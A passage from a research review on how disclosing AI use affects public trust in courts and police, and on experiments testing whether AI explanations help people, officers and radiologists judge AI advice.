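Concealment is also risky. Ober reports that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user admits it. If admitting it lowers trust by 16 percent and exposure lowers it by 24 percent (the second figure is invented), keeping quiet preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is below two in three. One employee with one cover letter might accept that risk. But a police force that uses a tool 200 times, with a 1 percent chance of exposure each time, has an 87 percent chance that at least one case will be exposed. In the long run, a public body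 that doesn't disclose its use of AI will usually have it disclosed by someone else, such as a journalist or defence lawyer.

A drop in trust can also be a sign that disclosure is working. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no statement about AI, a one-line statement or a detailed one. Only the detailed statement lowered trust, but both made readers more likely to check the article's sources, and the detailed one had the larger effect. The sample is small, so these results are only suggestive. Checking sources is sensible when a chatbot may have invented something, and under the second claim a judge should do the same with an AI-drafted police report.

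### Judges, police forces and registers

In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 Americans about judges who used AI to varying degrees in bail and sentencing decisions. Participants generally considered judges who relied on their own expertise more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants expressed more trust in AI-assisted decisions than White and Hispanic participants did, and considered those decisions fairer.

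Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84 percent of Black adults said that courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone who already doubts a judge's impartiality may have less to lose, and perhaps something to gain, when the judge consults a machine. This explanation is a guess, and it depends on people believing that the machine is less biased. An average across the whole public would have hidden the difference between groups.

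People probably dislike complete automation most. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI, or the two together. They concluded that full automation makes a decision seem less fair, while a combination may preserve trust. *Algorithms in the court* cites earlier studies in which people trusted human judges more than algorithms. The hopeful result for combinations fits poorly with Fine and colleagues' finding that people saw AI-assisted judges as less legitimate. Fine's sample was nearly seven times larger than Demir's, so a court should expect some loss of legitimacy when a judge announces the use of AI, even if the judge makes the final decision.

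These experiments can't separate dislike of AI in court from dislike of being told about it, a difference that matters to a court deciding what to disclose. If people object to the use of AI itself, disclosure has accurately informed them of something they oppose, and the court can keep their trust only by changing the practice or persuading them that it is sound.

Merely mentioning a technology can also lower trust in the police. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with high trust in the police expressed significantly less trust after a mention of licence-plate cameras.

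Some governments, including those of Canada and the UK, publish registers of the algorithms or AI systems their agencies use. Experimenters do not yet seem to have tested whether reading a register affects people's trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes the nearest evidence, a 2023 online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues. Giving people general information about ethical AI in government had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy. Their existing trust in government and their concerns about privacy predicted their answers better. A register entry is more specific than a general assurance, but it is less closely related to a citizen's own case than the explanations that raised trust in other experiments.

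*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register, argues that if public scrutiny ends with a register when it should begin there, the register may superficially steady trust and then erode it, because people can see that a system exists but cannot contest what it does. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. Testing it would require following the same people long enough for some to try to challenge a decision.

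### Who uses the tool

Schiff and colleagues tested whether the institution behind a tool affects trust. Between November 2021 and January 2022 they surveyed 4,198 Americans, who read that a law enforcement agency was considering an AI tool. Three details varied at random: whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the national FBI, whether the tool would predict where crime was likely or look for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version mentioned critics who warned of errors and privacy violations.

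People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use AI responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, or 0.24 standard deviations. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their data with it. Support for the plan was barely higher for the sheriff (2.84) than for the FBI (2.76), and both figures are slightly below the neutral midpoint.

Schiff and colleagues attribute the difference to the sheriff's closeness to the community, but politics probably explains much of it. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, and Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less.

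The agency's admission that it lacked expertise should have worried participants, but it made no detectable difference to their average trust in the agency. This is troubling for anyone who hopes that openness will help people place their trust well. The sentence may have been too mild, since it added that the agency hoped to have the resources later. But Schiff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a system's transparency and actual performance mattered much less to people than researchers expected. Officials most need information about how well a tool works, but this information seems to have surprisingly little influence on the public.

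People may rely on their view of the institution behind a tool when they cannot assess the facts themselves. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes research in Vienna on a tool that calculated people's carbon footprints. Users appreciated the detailed breakdown of the calculation, but it had little influence on them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit.

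### The average across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis also combined the results of 90 studies, published between 2017 and 2024, on whether people trust AI more when it is more explainable. They found an average correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in trust between people. In an experiment where half the participants received an explanation, it would correspond to a gap in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups, close to the size of the drop in the ChatGPT letter experiment.

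Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 percent of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Given the spread they report, the true correlation in a new study of the same general kind would be expected to fall anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. The average correlation is therefore a poor forecast for any particular police force or court.

The average also combines studies of many types of explanation, and a correlation doesn't show that explanation caused the trust. Atf and Lewis searched only for computer science publications that mentioned both explainability and trust, so their average is weak evidence about research published in public administration journals, where Grimmelikhuijsen, Schiff and their colleagues published. It also doesn't measure the effect of disclosing AI use, which is a different kind of transparency. A government that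 cited the average as proof that transparency raises trust would be applying a result about explanations to notices and registers, for which the evidence is neutral or negative.

### From a vignette to a real encounter

Participants in vignette experiments read more closely than most people read official information. Henning and Langenbach, for example, let participants finish only if they passed two attention checks. If only one in ten recipients of a real letter read the explanation, the average gain would fall from 1.22 points to 0.12. Explanations that reach people directly, such as a reason given in the refusal letter, should lose less of their effect than a page on a police website.

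Participants also have nothing at stake. They did not lose a daycare place, and nobody collected the taxes that Schiff and colleagues' respondents said they would pay. *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support* describes a survey experiment in Italy designed to reduce this problem. The design has about 12,000 people consider an algorithm that allocates vouchers, and lets them give up lottery tickets in return for an explanation, an appeal or an independent audit.

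Most of these experiments measure trust once, minutes after people read the text, so they can't detect how it changes later. A person may discover that the explanation was false, or hear from a neighbour whom the same camera misidentified, and an explanation that first raised trust could then make the sense of betrayal worse. An unpopular disclosure could also raise trust over time, if it gradually earns a police force a reputation for honesty.

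A vignette also leaves out the person who delivers the explanation. Someone the police stop after a face match hears the reason from an officer, who may be polite or contemptuous, and, unlike an online participant, cannot leave. If procedural fairness theory is right, the same accurate explanation could raise trust when the officer is polite and lower it when the officer is contemptuous.

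## Experiments on whether explanations improve users' decisions

An explanation that raises people's trust may still lead them to worse decisions. To test this, researchers ask people questions with known answers and give them advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong. In the standard task, the advice comes with or without an explanation, and participants answer before and after seeing it. Researchers can then count how often participants change their answers for better or worse. Most participants are members of the public recruited and paid online.

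In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on their grades, debts and family background. Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time on their own and 72.3 percent of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion. But the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 percent, so anyone who copied it would have done slightly better. A good explanation should make people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it is right and less likely when it is wrong. Participants switched 48 percent of the time when they began wrong and the AI was right, and 34 percent of the time when they began right and the AI was wrong.

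Some experiments show participants the advice immediately, without first recording their own answers. They can measure how often participants follow right and wrong advice, but not how often the advice changes their minds.

### Early findings and a possible mechanism

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a series of experiments with 3,800 people. The models all worked identically, but only some participants could see how. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This weakens Garrett and Rudin's case for readable models in court, because a judge who could spot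 a mistyped criminal record by reading a short rule may not do so in practice.

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was right, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The same year, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting advice, such as having them answer before seeing the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues report that these methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that participants liked them less.

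Other early results were more favourable. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several studies in which explanations increased accuracy. However, some of these compared people who received advice with explanations to people who received no advice, so the advice alone could have produced the improvement.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) proposed that the results were mixed because people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. For instance,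 a line drawn along the suggested route would let someone see at a glance whether it ran through a wall.

Suppose a mistake costs a participant £1 and the AI is wrong one time in four. A check is then worth up to 25p of effort if it catches every mistake, and 12.5p if it catches half. But a participant who believes the AI is wrong only one time in twenty would value even a perfect check at only 5p. An explanation should therefore improve decisions if it makes checking easier or more thorough. If it only makes the answer more convincing, it should lead people to check less and accept more mistakes.

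### How well people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. Neither adding an explanation nor stating the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

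Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI was equally accurate on two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
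| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the idea that what matters is whether users can check the AI's answer. Someone who knows birds can tell from the picture when the AI is wrong, but few people can check whether a hotel review is fake.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated this work with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read them. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

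That result could arise even if explanations only persuade people to follow the AI more often, without helping them judge its advice. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI was the stronger of the two, and anything that makes people follow a stronger AI more often will increase this gain. The analysis was also exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

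### More convincing without being more useful

Spillner and colleagues also tested whether the form of an explanation matters. Some participants saw no explanation, while the others saw which facts about the student had counted most, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or a written text. Texts and bar charts made people much more likely to switch to the AI's answer, although all three forms conveyed the same information. The table shows how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them.

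| Explanation | Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text | Experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart | Experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

People without AI experience followed the written text almost as often when it was misleading as when it was right. People with experience rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected about half of the right advice. But they followed the bar charts slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. These results come from small groups in an exploratory analysis, so the difference between texts and bar charts may be due to chance.

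Many participants barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the option that was clearly wrong, and 87 percent missed it. On that question, the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer. In general, participants spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that did not. An explanation is therefore least likely to expose an AI's mistake when the user has already made the same mistake.

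Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They asked 320 people to predict whether students had passed a course, or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations detectably changed people's accuracy. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of that increase came when the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not lead people to follow the model even more often, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

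These explanations gave participants little to check because they were about facts already shown in a table, such as a student's absences and hours of study. A participant could confirm that a student had missed two classes, but could not check whether missing two classes made failure more likely.

Understanding an AI's reasoning better may not change people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which written explanations greatly improved people's understanding of how a model had reasoned but did not affect whether they agreed with it. Marusich and colleagues also cite research in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

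Showing more of a system's workings can also make it more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the model GPT-5.1. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. Seeing these two extra verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The extra verdicts changed people's decisions only when they agreed with each other.

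Participants evidently took agreement between the verdicts as confirmation. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Outside the laboratory, agreement between two sources usually is some evidence that they are right, and the participants were applying this reasonable habit where it did not work. They could not discover this because nobody told them how often the AI was right when its verdicts agreed.

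The effect of such a display depends on how accurate the AI is, so a display that passes a test with an accurate tool could do harm with an inaccurate one. With an AI that was right 75 percent of the time, the separate verdicts raised participants' accuracy by about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. If people reacted in the same way to less accurate AIs, the gain would disappear with one that was right 55 percent of the time. Their accuracy would fall by about three points with one that was right 29 percent of the time, like the alerts from the hypothetical camera that scans few wanted people.

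### Evidence that people can check

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with the evidence behind an AI's answers. They asked 208 people to review its verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used, then chose to accept the verdict or do more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

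Participants accepted 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. The explanations did not detectably change either rate. Participants reported using the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other information, and 64 percent of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on links to outside sources. In this study, the documents opened in the same window, so participants could check an answer without leaving the task.

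People who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it (correlation 0.425) and less likely to use the documents (−0.29). The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence. It adds that people followed the AI 50 percent of the time when they reported using the documents and 64 percent when they did not.

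Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation between trusting the AI and following it across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar average levels of trust and of following, so combining them could not turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. One set of figures must be wrong. The positive figure is more plausible because it fits comments such as "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but it needs confirming.

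That comment also suggests that distrust led people to open the documents, rather than the documents making them distrustful. Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them. But it randomly assigned the explanations, so it better supports the claim that explanations add little when people can check the evidence themselves.

People may still misjudge the evidence they read. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants found a document more credible because it contained statistics. An AI might therefore convince such readers by quoting impressive but irrelevant figures.

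In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who were well equipped to check AI answers. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93 percent confidence. The other answered nitrogen. Anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could find the mistake in seconds, and the team correctly stayed with nitrogen.

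Teams were 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, which players could check against the question itself. When the AI systems gave conflicting answers, their confidence scores were nearly useless. Teams that chose an answer because of its score were right only 52 percent of the time.

Overall, the teams' final answers were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent before they saw the AI systems' answers and 59 percent for an AI system picked at random. This is better than Vaccaro and colleagues' findings would suggest, but the question writers had deliberately chosen questions on which people and AI had different strengths. The tournament was also not a controlled test of explanations, since systems that cited clues may also have given better answers. Teams named an explanation as their reason for only 4.4 percent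 of revised answers, and agreement between AI answers for more than half.

Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, but an explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was right. Of the leading features, only citing evidence both attracted players and was associated with correct answers.

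### Accepting a chatbot's answer without checking

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their three experiments, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while answering questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

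The researchers varied whether the assistant's answers were right. Access to right answers improved people's performance, while access to wrong ones made them less accurate than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer.

Such questions are usually easy to check. A 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. People therefore need a reason to check as well as an easy way to do it. In the cost-benefit reasoning above, even an effortless check seems worthless to someone who believes the AI is always right. This is a practical weakness of chatbot explanations, because fluent, confident prose gives readers no reason to be suspicious.

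AI advice also makes people less willing to say "I don't know", which may be the right answer for an officer comparing two blurred photographs. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

### Results that fit less well

Some explanations seem to help even people who don't check them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants over-relied less on chatbot answers that listed sources, although they opened any of the sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their contents. If so, participants were relying on a cue that worked only because the researchers had made sure that every source was accurate and of high quality. A chatbot that listed poor or invented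 sources could mislead people with the same cue.

The results from *Show me the evidence* also fit the mechanism poorly. Without an explanation, 83 percent of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had one. People with explanations checked less, yet they did not accept detectably more wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so reading an explanation may have been a quick way to check the verdict. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites similar evidence from another experiment, in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. It is also possible that the explanations in *Show me the evidence* did some harm that the experiment was too small to detect. Participants accepted 39 percent of wrong verdicts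 when they saw reasons for the verdict and 36 percent when they saw no explanation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to find. This is the hardest finding to explain, because we would expect the opposite. Reading the calculation may take up attention that people would otherwise give to whether the result is reasonable. They can then confirm that the model added up its factors correctly and still not know whether the total makes sense.

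Checking can also make people too sceptical. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Participants in every group thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. The study did not test explanations, but it suggests that people who spend their time fixing errors may come to reject good advice. The effect did not appear when the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, such as which words best showed the topic of a text.

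Even when a question has no right answer to check, an explanation can affect which advice people want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for their children. Participants most often preferred the adviser whose reasons matched their values but whose recommendation went against those values, choosing it 40 percent of the time. For example, someone who puts family first might prefer an adviser who recommends taking the promotion because the extra money would help the children. The experiment measured which adviser people would consult, not whether they followed its advice. People were also less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult one. When they considered new tasks, 12 percent did not want to consult any of the three, and 38 percent did not want any of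 them to act on their behalf.

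## Experiments with police officers and other professionals

Most experiments on AI advice use members of the public. Police officers and doctors know their subject, so they might be better at noticing when a tool is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison of bird and hotel-review tasks offers some support for this, because people who were good at a task also seemed good at deciding when to trust the AI. But an officer who knows a lot about burglars may know nothing about software that predicts what burglars do, and experts may be quicker to dismiss good advice because they are sure of themselves.

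### Where to intercept a suspect

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested AI advice on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three short scenarios in which suspects were fleeing (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places. In the robbery, two suspects drove off in a fast car. One place was near a motorway entrance, where officers would expect robbers to go, and the other was on the way to a neighbouring town.

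The researchers had interviewed police to learn which place officers would probably favour. They then randomly varied whether the system recommended that place or the other, and whether it gave a one-sentence reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages from 294 ratings.

| Place the system recommended | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
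|---|---|---|
| The one officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was 0.38 points higher, or about 0.3 standard deviations, when the advice matched professional judgment (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62 points). It was 0.13 points higher when the advice came with an explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Selten and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought, since even the contrary advice scored well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Some of the gap may also come from chance differences between the groups. Officers who received unexplained advice that matched their judgment reported more trust in technology generally than those who received unexplained contrary advice, though the researchers suggest that the advice itself may have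 caused this difference.

The finding that explanations had no effect needs a similar qualification. The confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40 points, so explanations could matter as much as agreement does. Still, the interval suggests that explanations affect officers' trust less than the average of about 0.4 standard deviations implied by Atf and Lewis's 90 studies. Explanations also seemed to help most when the advice contradicted the officers, which is when they would be most useful, but the experiment was too small to confirm this pattern. The explanations also gave officers little useful information. An experienced officer already knows that burglars often flee along quiet roads, and the officers were not told how often the system was right.

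Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. According to the researchers' statistical model, officers who rated their trust at 4 followed the advice about 52 percent of the time, and those who rated it at 6 did so about 63 percent of the time. At that rate, the extra 0.38 points of trust would lead only about two more officers in a hundred to follow the advice. The link may not be causal, because officers who already preferred a place would tend both to go there and to rate advice to go there highly.

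*Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), a thesis on the same experiment, adds a group of officers who saw the two places but received no recommendation. In the robbery and the stabbing, they clearly preferred the place the researchers had predicted. In the burglary they split evenly, so for roughly a third of the ratings, officers had no shared professional judgment that the advice could match or contradict. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much it matters whether the advice agrees with officers' own judgment.

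Across the three scenarios, officers advised to go to the expected place chose it more often than officers who received no advice. Advice to go to the less obvious place made no detectable difference overall. In the stabbing scenario, however, only 8 percent of officers without advice chose the less obvious place, and significantly more chose it when the system recommended it without giving a reason. This was one positive result among several tests on small groups, so it may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to conclude that officers never defer to a machine.

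Familiarity with a system could also change the results. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias appears mainly in fields such as aviation, where people have used highly reliable systems for years. The officers in this study used the mock system for a few minutes. They were also volunteers, since the police departments sent the survey to about 400 officers and fewer than a third completed enough of it to be included.

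### Agreement as evidence

Selten and colleagues call their finding confirmation bias, which in this setting is much the same as selective adherence. However, trusting advice more because it agrees with you can be sensible. Suppose an officer and a tool choose independently between two places, and each is right 70 percent of the time. The tool is then right 84 percent of the time when they agree and 50 percent of the time when they disagree. An unbiased officer would therefore give higher trust ratings to advice that agreed with their own choice.

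This experiment could not show that officers discount contrary advice too much. That would require knowing how often the officers and the tool are right, but the suspects were imaginary, so there was no correct place to wait for them.

The result is easier to work out when an officer completely ignores contrary advice. In the invented example below, an officer is right in 70 of 100 decisions between two options and a tool is right in 80. Their mistakes are unrelated in the first column and tend to be the same in the second, as they might be if the tool had been trained on records of earlier police decisions.

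| Who is right | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 65 |
| Only the officer | 14 | 5 |
| Only the tool | 24 | 15 |
| Neither | 6 | 15 |

An officer who follows the tool only when it agrees with them makes the same decisions as an officer without a tool, and gets 70 right. In the first column, this avoids all 14 mistakes that only the tool makes, but keeps all 24 of the officer's mistakes that the tool could have corrected. An officer who always followed the tool would get 80 right.

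This matters for the claim that officials must understand a tool to weigh its outputs. If officials reject a tool's advice only because it is unwelcome, their decisions are no better than before they had the tool. Regular rejections may still look like careful oversight, and they do protect the public from some of the tool's errors. Officials may also become more confident in their decisions, since the tool's advice now matches most of them.

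That approval is weaker evidence that the tool is right when the tool has learned some of the police's own errors. The officer and the tool then agree 80 times instead of 62, but they are right in only 81 percent of those cases instead of 90 percent. Selten and colleagues worry about this problem. They also worry that if developers remove a bias from a tool, it will contradict officers who hold that bias, and those officers will then distrust it.

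### Stereotypes

Selten and colleagues cite experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. This is harder to defend than following advice that matches professional intuition, because stereotypes have much less claim to be knowledge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find automation bias.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated their design with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they didn't find selective adherence either. The survey took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, people can suppress selective adherence when they know what to look for. One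 survey can't establish this, since civil servants may differ from the public in other ways, or may have been careful about how their answers would look.

### Retired officers and predicted crime

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested much fuller explanations of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime is likely to happen. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. They chose retired officers because serving officers were hesitant to take part while the EU's new AI law was under discussion.

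In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose one of four places to patrol. They then saw the system's choice and made a final decision. They had three minutes per round and gained or lost ten points depending on whether they were right. One group saw only the system's choice. The other groups also saw its reasons as text, in visual form, or both. The reasons included a confidence score, a similar past case, and how much each factor, such as earlier crimes or the weather, had affected the choice.

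Retired officers who saw the combined explanation trusted the system more than the other officers did, with an average score of 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to +100, but they did not make better decisions. Among the public, the type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust or decisions, although people who saw the visual or combined version gave higher usefulness ratings than people who saw no explanation.

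The twelve officers were split into four groups of about three, which is too few to support a conclusion about trust. One officer in the group without explanations considered the use of AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong". If this officer gave a score of −50 where a colleague would have given +50, that alone would lower the average of the nine officers who did not receive the combined explanations by 11 points, more than half of the difference between them and the combined group. Mehrotra and colleagues nevertheless write that the combined explanations "significantly" raised officers' trust, without reporting a statistical test for this group.

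The result on decisions is just as uncertain, because the three officers made 24 decisions in total. If the combined explanation had raised their success rate from 50 to 60 percent, they would have made only two or three more correct decisions, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The experiment with the public provides much stronger evidence on this point because it had 45 people in each group.

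The test has a further problem that affects both groups. The crimes were imaginary, so the researchers decided in advance which place was right in each round. The notes pointed to the right place in five rounds and the system in four. The officers were right about four times on average and the public about three. The officers did no better than someone who always followed the system, and a little worse than someone who always followed the notes.

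Participants could have been right in six of the eight rounds by following the notes whenever the notes described them as knowing the area well, and the system otherwise. The notes were right in all four rounds in which they gave that description, and in only one of the other four. The strength of the system's own data did not indicate whether its advice was right. The system was right in two of the four rounds in which the researchers had classed it as highly trustworthy, and in two of the four in which they had classed it as less so. Even an explanation that conveyed this classification perfectly could not have helped anyone separate the system's good advice from its bad advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a detailed explanation can seem useful without being so, but weak evidence about explanations that contain information about when a tool fails.

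The participants' comments show how experience changed their use of the advice. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and looked at the system afterwards, and some said that they valued it when it agreed with them. Members of the public more often accepted the advice straight away. Twelve of them said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the system's answer because checking it was too much effort. Vasconcelos's cost-benefit account of checking would predict this.

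### Radiologists and the weight of a prediction

Experts can fail to benefit from advice even when they have no stereotype or favourite theory to defend. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have (such as a patient's medical history), or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions, on average, did not.

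Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, although both may depend on the same features of the same image. The second mistake is a form of double counting, which a judge can also do with a risk score. If a harmless shadow looks like disease, it may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, and a radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence will become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Giving the predictions too little weight causes harm when the two disagree, because the radiologist may dismiss a correct prediction.

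From outside, this can look exactly like selective adherence, since the expert welcomes agreement and discounts disagreement. But the remedy depends on the cause. Asking radiologists to be more open-minded would not tell them how accurate the AI is or how far its evidence overlaps with theirs. Their medical training didn't teach them this either, because these are facts about the tool. Likewise, police officers' experience of burglaries doesn't teach them these facts about an AI tool they use.

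The finding supports a narrow version of the claim that users need to understand a tool. It shows that professionals lose the benefit of good predictions when they misjudge how much the predictions add to what they know, but not that teaching them would solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to a human or the AI alone rather than to a human with AI assistance.

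One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since developed a similar proposal with the cardiologist Eric Topol. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a version in which the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Keeping their roles separate is meant to stop radiologists from ignoring the AI's predictions or deferring to them too much.

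Police forces and courts have less freedom to divide cases in this way. A hospital might let software clear the simplest scans, but if a court let software decide the simplest bail cases, those decisions would be fully automated, which Demir and colleagues found people consider less fair. Dividing the steps of a single case between software and people is more realistic. For instance, software could search a list for possible matches, and an officer could then compare the faces without seeing the software's confidence scores.

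### What the Dutch researchers now recommend

Two of the researchers who worked on the escape route experiment later co-wrote *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025). The three draw partly on their work at the Netherlands' police laboratory for AI. They regard a well-designed explanation as one of several influences that can move an officer towards appropriate reliance, so they propose a model for working out which characteristics of the person and the task matter in a particular organisation. Ideally, an explanation should give an officer grounds for deciding whether to follow the advice, reject it or cross-check it.

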